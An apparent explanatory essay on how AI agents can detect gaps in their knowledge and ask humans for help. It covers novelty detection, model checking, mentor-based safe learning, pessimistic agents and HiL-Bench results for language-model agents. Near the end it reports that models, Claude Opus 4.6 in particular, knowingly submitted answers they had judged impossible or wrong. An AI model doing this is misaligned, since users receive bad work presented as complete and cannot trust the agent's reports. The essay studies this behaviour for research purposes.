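Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize popular detectors that reuse a model trained for another task in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that some of these detectors measure the model's uncertainty and others measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, but that neither is the same as the input being new.

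Suppose a model has learned to sort files into "unneeded" and "in use". It may be unsure about a quarterly report that a colleague opens twice a year, even though that kind of file is familiar. A scanned court order may be new to the model, but if the scan is old and nobody has opened it, the model may be almost certain that nobody needs it. A detector based on uncertainty would flag the report and accept the court order.

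According to Li and colleagues, these mismatches cause errors that cannot be removed, and several popular improvements do not fix the problem: larger models and data sets, combining the two kinds of detector, better ways of representing a model's uncertainty, and training on examples of unusual inputs. They also find fundamental limitations in methods that model the inputs directly.

Even a perfect novelty detector would be an unreliable guide to when the agent should ask. Suppose the marketing department switches to new presentation software, and a year later its first drafts in the new format are ready for deletion. Deleting them is as safe as deleting the earlier drafts was, but the agent asks about every one because they all look unlike the files it learned from.

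The opposite failure, missing a change that matters, is more dangerous. Suppose an old cafeteria menu is safe to delete on Sunday. On Monday, someone sues the company over food poisoning, and a lawyer adds the menu to the legal department's list of files that must be kept. The detector calculates its score from the file's name, date, size and contents, none of which have changed, so the score stays the same. If menus on the list look just like other menus, the detector's AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5, no better than guessing.

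In machine learning, a change in the inputs alone, like the new format, is a "covariate shift", and a change in the right answer for a given input, like the lawsuit, is a "concept shift". A novelty detector checks for covariate shifts, not the concept shifts that the agent needs to ask about.

The two often go together, and then a novelty detector can be very useful. For example, when the agent moves from the marketing drive to the legal department's, someone has to notice that it needs new calibration cases. Contracts and court filings look different from advertising drafts, so a detector would probably raise many alarms on the first day. A legal hold might also leave a trace on a single file. If the lawyer opens the menu to copy it, the agent sees that someone has just read a file nobody had touched for years.

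### Rejecting every hypothesis at once

An agent can check how well its hypotheses fit what it observes, which statisticians call model checking. If they all fit badly, it can in principle detect an error that comes from outside its hypothesis space, even though it gives no probability to anything there.

George Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, distinguished estimation from criticism. In estimation, a statistician assumes a model is right and works out which of its hypotheses the data favor. In criticism, she asks whether the model as a whole would produce data like these.

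The file-clearing agent had two models of how people use the shared drive, which put the rate of wrong deletions at 0.1 and 0.3 percent. Suppose someone examines 1,000 of its deletions and finds that 12 were wrong. The true rate is 1.2 percent, mostly because of legal holds, which neither model includes. Updating by Bayes' law and checking the models lead to very different conclusions:

| | Model with a rate of 0.1% | Model with a rate of 0.3% |
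|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions it predicts | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of 12 or more | Less than one in a billion | About 7 in 100,000 |
| Probability before the audit | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after the audit | About 0.001% | About 99.999% |

Using only Bayes' law, the agent becomes almost certain that the second model is right, because 12 wrong deletions are more than 70,000 times as likely under it as under the first. But the check shows that 12 would be very unlikely under either model. An agent with a rule such as "ask if the chance of a result this extreme is below one in a thousand" would now ask someone, although it still has no concept of a legal hold.

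The check uses the chance of 12 or more wrong deletions because the chance of one exact result can be tiny even when a model is correct. For example, any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million trillion trillion, so that low probability alone is no reason to conclude that the coin is unfair.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that checks like this are an essential part of good Bayesian work, even though they don't apply Bayes' law. On their account, a check can show that a model is wrong before anyone has a better one. This is the best reply to the claim that detection is impossible in principle. It is also consistent with Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster can't doubt her own calibration, because an agent steps outside its own beliefs to run the check. The agent's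 designers have to add the check deliberately.

A check can reveal a misfit only in what it measures, so Dawid's weather forecaster would still pass a check on the total number of rainy days.

A flexible model can also pass a check when it shouldn't. Suppose the agent had allowed for any rate of wrong deletions between 0 and 100 percent, instead of just two rates. After the audit, it would estimate a rate of about 1.2 percent, which fits the 12 wrong deletions in 1,000. It would conclude that colleagues use more old files than it had thought, and nothing would alert it that it was missing an explanation, legal holds.

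### A robot that doubts its interpretation of a push

The robot arm that Bobu and colleagues studied runs a check of this kind whenever a person guides or pushes it. Each of its hypotheses, θ, describes what the person might care about, such as keeping the cup away from a laptop. A hypothesis gives every possible movement u a cost, C(u), which is low if the movement serves that aim. The robot assumes that people choose movements with probability

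P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β · C(u)) / Σ exp(−β · C(u′)),

where the sum runs over all the movements u′ that the person could have made. The number β measures how closely the person's behavior follows the hypothesis. If β is 0 the person moves at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they choose the cheapest movement.

Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it together with θ. Suppose a person can push in three directions, and a hypothesis gives one direction a cost of 0 and the other two a cost of 1 each:

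| β | Probability of the cheapest push | Probability of a given costly push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

If the person makes the push that takes the least effort, a high β explains it best. If they make one that takes much more effort, the best explanation under this hypothesis is that they are pushing at random. If every hypothesis leads to that explanation, the robot can infer that none of them explains the push.

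Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask the person to clarify if the most probable β is below a set threshold for every hypothesis. In other settings, it might ignore the push and carry on. It does this automatically if it is sure that β is 0, because a random push is equally likely under every hypothesis and so doesn't change its beliefs.

In their first experiment, 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses covered only efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues tried four cases:

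| What people tried to do | Was it in the hypothesis space? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right aim, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear aim, and low confidence in every hypothesis |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Low confidence from some demonstrations, but from others high confidence that the laptop mattered |
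| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right aim from all 12 together |

In the third case, some people's movements also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop. One of the robot's hypotheses explained those movements well, so the robot became confident in it even though it was wrong. The robot was less confident when it used all 12 demonstrations, because other people had ignored the laptop.

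The last case is a false alarm. By the robot's measure, the ideal movement immediately lowers the cup to just above the table, then slides it along at that height. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like a mistake by that measure. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong assumption about how people move.

Estimating β and θ together takes too long while a person is pushing the arm, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut. The robot works out which of the features it knows about the push changed, then calculates the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. Its estimate of β is

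k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest one, and k and λ are constants. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so the estimate is high. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, much of the effort is unexplained and the estimate is low.

To learn which estimates of β count as low, the robot needed pushes that the researchers had already labeled. They asked 12 more people to correct particular features, and knew in each case whether the robot's model included the feature. Estimates of β were significantly higher when it did. The researchers therefore calibrated the test for misfit using their own knowledge of what the model was missing.

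Another 12 people then corrected the arm in four tasks, without knowing which method it was using. In two of the tasks, the robot could not represent what they wanted, for example that it should hold the cup upright. With a fixed β, it treated these corrections as instructions about the features it did know, and in one illustrated case its path began to oscillate. With the new method, the arm's movement ended up significantly closer to the desired one in these two tasks, and about as close as with a fixed β in the two where the robot could represent what people wanted. Participants agreed that the new method made fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't find it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

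This is good evidence that a robot can notice a gap in its hypothesis space and limit the damage. It is weaker evidence about asking for help, because the robot in the user study responded to a poor fit by learning less from the push. Bobu and colleagues did not test how people would respond if the robot stopped to ask.

They think the greatest limitation is that a rich enough hypothesis space will usually contain a hypothesis that fits a given demonstration, even when the correct one is missing. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations, until no single hypothesis can explain them all. This probably matters more for a language model than for a robot arm that considers three features, since a language model can generate a plausible reason for almost any instruction.

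Bobu and others later studied what the robot should ask for. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), a person teaches the robot a missing feature by guiding the robot from positions where the feature is strongly present to positions where it is absent. The robot can then add the feature to its hypotheses.

### When identical cases turn out differently

The agent in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* can tell that it is missing something without measuring how well its beliefs fit the evidence. It assumes that its reward depends only on the state of the world, so if two situations are the same in every respect it knows about but lead to different rewards, they must differ in some respect it doesn't know about.

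In the main example, an agent chooses seed and fertilizer for a barley farm, and one year a fungus it has never heard of deforms much of the crop. The agent can tell from the harvest that its model is incomplete, but growing more barley would probably never give it the concept of a fungus or of fungicide. It has to get those concepts from an expert.

When the agent finds that its known goals don't account for its rewards, it asks the expert, in effect, "Besides a large harvest and high protein, what else do I care about?" The expert might answer "bad publicity". The agent then adds this variable to its model and works out how it relates to the others.

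The expert makes this much easier than it would be in practice. She knows the whole problem, always gives sincere, correct and relevant answers, and introduces at most one new term at a time. Once she has named a variable, the agent can observe it in every later trial. If the file-clearing agent had such an expert, it could see which files were under a legal hold as soon as she mentioned the term.

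The agent learned 10 randomly generated problems, each with 21 variables and more than two million possible states. It began with two of the variables and received 3,000 pieces of evidence, counting both its own trials and the expert's messages. The table shows how much less reward per decision its final policy earned, on average, than the best possible policy. Individual rewards ranged from 0 to 50.

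| | Problem where the agent did best | Problem where it did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores evidence that its model is incomplete | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Revises its model and asks the expert | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The agent recovered most of what it would have lost by ignoring the evidence. Its own questions don't account for all of that recovery, because the expert also volunteered advice when the agent had been performing badly. She decided when to give this advice, so the trigger came from outside the agent, and she could mention actions the agent had never heard of. The experiments don't separate the effect of the volunteered advice from the effect of the agent's questions.

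The agent's test also relies on rewards not varying by chance. If they did, two identical situations with different results would prove nothing, and the agent would need many more cases to rule out chance. In 2019, Craig Innes and Alex Lascarides, two of the researchers who developed the barley agent, extended the approach to tasks in which one decision affects the next, but the agent still relied on an expert.

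### Evidence that arrives after the act

An agent can calculate a novelty score before it acts, because the score depends only on the input. To detect misfit, the agent needs an observation that its hypotheses fail to explain, and often it gets one only by acting. The robot arm gets this evidence in time, because a person can push it while it is still carrying the cup. The barley agent gets it after losing a harvest, but can do better next season. If the file-clearing agent gets it only after deleting a file, it can't undo the deletion.

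Sometimes the agent could find the evidence first. An agent that considered only "unneeded" and "used by a colleague" would have trouble explaining an email from a law firm that mentions the menu. But the agent searches for evidence about those two possibilities, so it may never look at the messages that would reveal its mistake.

Suppose an agent deletes 100 files a day, and 1 percent of them are under legal hold. The first complaint comes 90 days after it starts, when a lawyer asks for a file it deleted on the first day. The agent's hypotheses explain everything it sees until that complaint, by which time it has deleted about 90 files under hold.

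If the agent had moved the files to a bin and erased each one after 120 days, the company could still recover all 90. If it had erased them after 60 days, about 30 would be gone, including the one the lawyer wants.

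## Can any rule for asking guarantee that the agent asks in time?

If a deleted file stays in a bin for 120 days, a warning after 90 days still leaves time to restore it. But an agent has to ask before it takes an action that can't be undone. Researchers have proved that certain rules make an agent do this, though each proof assumes something about the cases the agent will meet. A short argument shows why every such proof must make an assumption of this kind.

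### Two menus that look the same

Suppose a lawyer has put one of two old cafeteria menus on the legal department's list of files to keep, without opening the menu. The agent can't see the list, so it has observed exactly the same things about both menus by the time it acts.

A self-assessed trigger turns what the agent has observed into a probability of asking:

P(ask) = q(observations).

The function q can be as complicated as a designer likes. It can use the value of information, a catch-all hypothesis, calibrated confidence, a novelty score and a test for misfit, because the agent calculates all of these from its observations and programming. If the observations are the same for both menus, q gives the same number, so the agent is equally likely to ask about either.

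Suppose the agent meets 10,000 menus like these, and 1 in 1,000 is under legal hold:

| Share of menus it asks about | Holds it catches | Unnecessary questions | Menus under hold it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 9,990 | 0 |
| 10%, chosen at random | 1 | 999 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each catch costs 999 unnecessary questions. Asking at random reduces the catches and the questions by the same proportion.

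Asking about every menu may still be worth it. If each question costs 0.1, asking 10,000 questions costs 1,000 and prevents losses of 10,000. But like an equal reserve for every action, asking every time doesn't help the agent identify the ten menus. To do that, it needs to observe some difference between those menus and the others.

The argument doesn't apply when the observations differ, even slightly. Suppose lawyers have recently opened 30 percent of the menus they put under hold, and someone has recently opened 1 percent of the others. An agent that asks about recently opened menus catches three of the ten holds, on average, and asks about 100 unnecessary questions. That is about 33 unnecessary questions per hold caught, instead of 999, but the agent still deletes the other seven menus under hold. If nothing else the agent observes differs, no rule can make it ask more than 30 − 1 =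 29 percentage points more often in dangerous cases than in safe ones.

A guarantee therefore requires assuming that no dangerous case looks exactly like a safe one, or at least that such cases can do only limited harm.

### Answering only when certain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that, for each input, either predicts the output or returns "I don't know". It starts with a hypothesis space that contains the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in a run must be within ε of the truth. When the learner returns "I don't know", it observes the output, possibly with noise. There is a limit on how many times it can do this, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

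The simplest method works when the hypothesis space is finite and the answers contain no noise. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. It asks when any two of these hypotheses disagree about a new input, and otherwise makes the prediction they share. Each answer rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions.

Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who either is. With 10 patrons, there are 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner needs at most 89 questions to predict fights, even though 1,024 different groups could turn up.

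If the truth is among the 90 pairs, the learner asks before every mistake it might otherwise make. Suppose it isn't. Ann starts fights and Ben stops them, but only when Cal is away. A learner that considers only pairs of one instigator and one peacemaker could meet these three evenings:

| Who is in the bar | What its remaining hypotheses predict | What the learner does | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
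| Ann | They disagree | Asks | A fight |
| Ann and Ben | They disagree | Asks | No fight |
| Ann, Ben and Cal | No fight | Predicts no fight | A fight |

After two questions only one hypothesis is left, and the learner never asks again.

As Li and colleagues point out, a learner that has ruled out every hypothesis knows that the truth is outside its space. But when there are only two possible answers, a learner using this method can never rule out every hypothesis. It asks only when some hypotheses predict a fight and others don't, so at least one survives either answer. An agent that used this method to sort files into "delete" and "keep" would have the same problem. If the truth is outside the space, the definition no longer guarantees accuracy, but it still limits how often the learner can say "I don't know", so the learner must eventually stop asking. Li and colleagues stipulate that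 the space contains the truth, so whoever writes down the hypotheses has to make sure that it does.

Certainty can also take a huge number of questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a worst case in which the learner has to find the one positive input among 2ⁿ, and may not be sure which it is until it has seen 2ⁿ − 1 of them. With 20 yes-or-no features, that is more than a million inputs. A learner that guessed "negative" until proved wrong would make only one mistake, but even that is too many if the positive input is a catastrophe.

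*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this framework as giving wrong answers an infinite penalty. The paper drops the assumption that the truth is in the hypothesis space and aims for a weaker guarantee, a limit on regret. Regret is the gap between a learner's performance and that of some benchmark.

### Learning from a mentor

The benchmark can be a person. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that acts for T steps and wants to avoid any irreparable mistake. On each step it sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, whose action it then takes. Each action has some chance μ of avoiding catastrophe on that step, assuming none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these chances, so

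regret = Π μₜ(mentor's action) − Π μₜ(agent's action).

Small risks add up over many steps because the chances of staying safe on each step multiply. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe on each step has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking what the mentor would do. Plaut and colleagues want both the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks to approach zero as T grows.

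They assume that the mentor's answers carry over between similar inputs, which they call local generalization. If the agent sees x and copies what the mentor would do in a different case x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

Even with this assumption, an agent can't achieve both aims in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

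The proof divides the possible inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, but learning which one doesn't help the agent choose in other sections. The wrong action carries a small risk of catastrophe, which is greatest in the middle of a section and zero at its edges. Suppose L is 1 and the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections, asking 1,000 questions. It never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

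If the agent has never asked for help in a section, it is in the same position as with the two menus. Everything it has seen so far would look the same whether the first action is safe or the second is.

### An agent that asks about unfamiliar cases

The proof relies on a mentor whose behavior can switch at any of an unlimited number of places. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this set is simple enough to learn. Simplicity is usually measured by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of inputs for which the set contains a policy matching every possible way to assign one of two actions to each input. Policies of the form "delete files older than c months" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single file, one of these policies deletes it and another keeps it, but with two files of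 different ages, no policy deletes the newer one and keeps the older one.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, Plaut and colleagues rely on a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension. For two possible actions, the algorithm works like this:

1. Before starting, the agent replaces the set of policies with a finite list that approximates all of them, and gives each policy on the list the same weight.
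2. On each step, with a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor. It lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor, and selects one that disagrees as little as possible.
3. If it didn't ask, it selects a policy at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. It looks through its stored cases for the nearest one where the mentor took the action that the selected policy now proposes. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor, follows the answer, and stores the case.
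5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions in step 2 limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check in step 4 limits the damage from each one. If L is 1 and every mistake is within 0.00001 of a stored case, 1,000 mistakes add at most 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. With the right settings, both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero as T grows.

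Only step 4 is a self-assessed trigger. In step 2, the agent asks questions at a fixed rate, whatever it believes about the current case, so these questions are random audits that its own software runs. So the best-known type of proof that an agent can learn from a mentor while asking less and less includes an outside trigger.

The two menus violate the assumptions behind this result. In the model, the mentor's policy depends only on the input that the agent sees, which leaves out information that only the human has. If the manager keeps one menu and deletes the other after checking the legal department's list, no such policy matches what she does.

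### How the assumptions hold up

Plaut and colleagues argue that local generalization, which means carrying knowledge over between similar situations, is fundamental to learning, and they cite research in psychology and education. They also prove that some such assumption is needed, because without local generalization catastrophe is unavoidable in the worst case, even when the set of policies has a finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated. They note that knowing the set of policies is a standard assumption in this field. They also think that if nobody can act safely as the mentor in some application, it may be better to avoid that application.

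*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) contains their fullest defense of local generalization. On an X-ray, a spot of 3 millimeters and one of 3.1 millimeters probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, local generalization might fail for a distance measure that only compared sizes, but a better measure would treat the two spots as very different. The agent only needs to be told how far a new case is from the stored ones. It doesn't need to know L or understand how the measure works.

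This makes the agent's job easier, but as with other novelty detectors, someone still has to supply a suitable measure. If nobody knows about the jump, the agent will treat the larger spot as familiar and won't ask. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has. They also list two limitations. The agent must know the set of policies, and it must be able to observe the full state of its environment, which the file-clearing agent can't do.

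The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to environments where the agent's actions affect what it faces next, sometimes permanently. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which until it tries one. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as successful, since it does as well as anyone could there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

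They reach the new result in three stages. First, they adapt any suitable algorithm that learns from feedback on every step so that it learns from occasional random questions instead. Then they add the rule about asking in unfamiliar cases, so that the algorithm avoids catastrophe. Finally, without changing the algorithm further, they prove that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor over a long enough run.

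The agent does become self-sufficient, but extremely slowly. The main term in the limit on questions is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in which cases can differ. Here is that term for a million steps, leaving out constants and other factors:

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

With more dimensions, the agent needs many more stored cases before every new case is close to a stored one. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

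### Pessimism about anything unprecedented

Another approach is to make the hypothesis space so large that the truth is almost bound to be in it. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent whose hypotheses are "world-models", complete accounts of how observations and rewards follow from actions. The set can include every world whose probabilities a computer program could approximate. On each step, the agent does the following:

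1. It ranks the world-models by how probable it now thinks they are, and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a set level β, such as 95 percent.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the models it has kept. It chooses the plan for which this worst case is best.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world.
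4. If the mentor would beat the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero, the agent lets the mentor act. Otherwise it follows its plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They don't say how long either takes, and they say that regret can't be bounded in such general environments because of traps.

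Their safety result covers the agent's whole lifetime, starting with the first step. Take any event E that has never happened, such as the agent deleting a contract. The chance that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c depends on E. As β approaches 1, this approaches certainty. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

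The proof uses a world-model that matches the true one until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until then the two models predict the same things, so no observation can change c, the ratio of the pessimistic model's probability to the true model's. Other rules fail because two worlds can look the same, but here that sameness ensures that the agent always keeps the pessimistic model if β is high enough. Any plan that brings about E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either finds another plan or defers.

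The guarantee requires a high level of pessimism, β. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.001. With β at 95 percent, the formula gives a number far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. For a 99 percent guarantee, β has to be 99.99999 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, so that the agent learns enough to make the true model much more probable. This would raise w, but c would stay the same. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that he wasn't sure how useful it would be at the level of pessimism that safety requires.

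Almost every action is also unprecedented under some description. For example, the agent has never deleted file number 48,213 before. If it treated all such events as possible disasters, it would always defer. But the probabilities of all its models add up to one, so only a limited number of events can have a large c. For a given β, the formula guarantees protection only against those events.

If the file-clearing agent worked this way, it wouldn't delete its first contract or its first menu without the manager. Once she had deleted a few old menus, "an old menu gets deleted" would no longer be unprecedented, so the guarantee would no longer cover it. The theorem also wouldn't cover "a menu under legal hold gets deleted" if the hold left no trace in the agent's actions or observations, because a program has to be able to work out from those whether E has happened.

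The guarantee also depends on the mentor not causing the disaster herself. Cohen and Hutter think this is a safer assumption than assuming she would step in to prevent it. She might not recognize a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, but she would be unlikely to carry one out.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models and call this innocuous because the set can be so large. This is probably the best answer to the objection that nobody can list every possibility, since a designer who includes every computable world doesn't have to list any. The designer only has to believe that a computer could in principle approximate how the world behaves. But Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that no real agent can do the calculations, and they hope that practical approximations will keep the same properties. An approximation would probably have to leave out most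 of those worlds, and someone would then have to vouch that the true one was still included.

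## How often do today's language-model agents notice what they are missing?

The agents that companies use today have no such guarantee. A language-model agent asks when its model happens to produce a question, and nobody can calculate in advance how often that will be. Researchers instead measure it by taking a task that an agent can do, removing some of the information or making it vague, and counting how often the agent asks for it.

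### Gaps planted in coding and database work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) started with 300 tasks that leading models could mostly do. Half are changes to real software and half are questions to answer from a database. Trained annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. About 42 percent of the gaps are missing values, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36 percent are ambiguous requests. The rest are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California schools that names schools in the south.

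The agent can discover many of the gaps only after it has started work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it could only read the task description. To ask about a gap, the agent sends a question to another language model, which simulates a human and compares the question with the annotators' list of gaps. If the question targets a gap on the list, the model replies with the answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

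In the table below, recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that addressed a gap. An agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks | Model | Passes when told everything | Passes when it has to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
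| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

(The paper's text gives the best pass rates as 38 and 12 percent, but its tables agree on 39 and 9.)

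Pass rates fall so steeply because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass. Suppose Claude finds each of the four gaps in a typical database task with probability 0.61. It would then find all four in about 14 percent of attempts (0.61⁴), and in at least one of three attempts on about 36 percent of tasks. This estimate treats gaps and attempts as independent, which they surely aren't, but it is close to the actual 39 percent. So overlooked gaps could account for nearly all of Claude's drop on database tasks.

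All four models passed fewer of the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because the models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill gaps with confident guesses. A term peculiar to one company's database is easier to recognize as unfamiliar.

### Gaps overlooked and gaps ignored

Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. In one common pattern, the agent forms a wrong belief and never notices a gap, so a rule that turns its doubts into questions can't help. For example, when GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Even when the two GPT models could ask questions, wrong beliefs made up 79 and 84 percent of their reasoning failures on database tasks.

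In other failures, the agent notices the problem and carries on anyway. Trinh and colleagues consider this typical of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer. They report that, in runs where it had no way to ask, Claude knowingly submitted bad work in 45 percent (9 of 20) of the failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. When it could ask, the count was 8 of 20, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the difference between models is less clear than the 45 percent suggests. These failures should be easier to fix, since the agent already has the signal and only needs to act on it.

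Instructions can make a large difference to how often an agent asks for help. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools, some of which discourage the model from asking once it has begun to write code. In OpenAI's Codex with the default settings, GPT-5.5 passed 7 percent of the tasks. The researchers then gave it a new tool for asking, guidance on when to use it, and a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask. Its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and its pass rate rose to 53 percent. Similar changes raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate in Claude Code only from 3 to 15 percent. The changes had more effect on Claude when the researchers removed an exception that let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer.

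The new instructions were general and didn't reveal what was missing from any particular task, so GPT-5.5 must have been able to represent many of the gaps it had failed to consider. But even with the best instructions, every agent did much worse than when it had all the information at the start, and recall remained the weak point.

### Training a model to ask

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Trinh and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3 32B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. The model received 0.3 for each question that identified a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found.

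This reward penalizes unnecessary questions. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and one that doesn't loses 0.1. If a question has probability p of finding a new gap, its expected reward is 0.55p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 15 percent. The model therefore learns to ask even when a question will probably be irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 other tasks of each kind. Recall, precision and pass rates all improved. The version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning rules of thumb for one domain.

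This is the best evidence so far that training can improve a self-assessed trigger. But the model may only have learned a longer checklist, rather than a general ability to notice that something is missing. Annotators planted the same three types of gap in both domains, using the same seven criteria, so a model that had learned to look for undefined thresholds, vague words and conflicting instructions would ask better questions in both. One way to check would be to train a model on missing values and ambiguous requests, then test it on contradictions.

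A longer checklist would still be useful, because many gaps in everyday work are probably of familiar kinds. If the company told the file-clearing agent to delete "old files", a model trained this way might well ask how old. But an instruction to delete files that nobody has opened for three years contains no missing value, vague word or contradiction, and the agent can follow it exactly and still delete files under legal hold.

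Scores have since risen sharply, so the spring results no longer fairly represent what the best models can do. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, passing 28 percent of all tasks. By late October, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80 percent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 67 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65. If these are also pass rates for the whole benchmark, as they appear to be, the same rough calculation implies that Muse Wonder finds about four gaps in five.

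There are some reasons to be cautious about the October scores. The list gives one number per model, so a high score could come from asking well-chosen questions or from asking a great many. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and developers could have trained their models on similar ones. Scale Labs says it features a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, though two of the top three models come from one company. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, founded Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark (Clubic, *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »*). GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that the improvement isn't limited to Meta.

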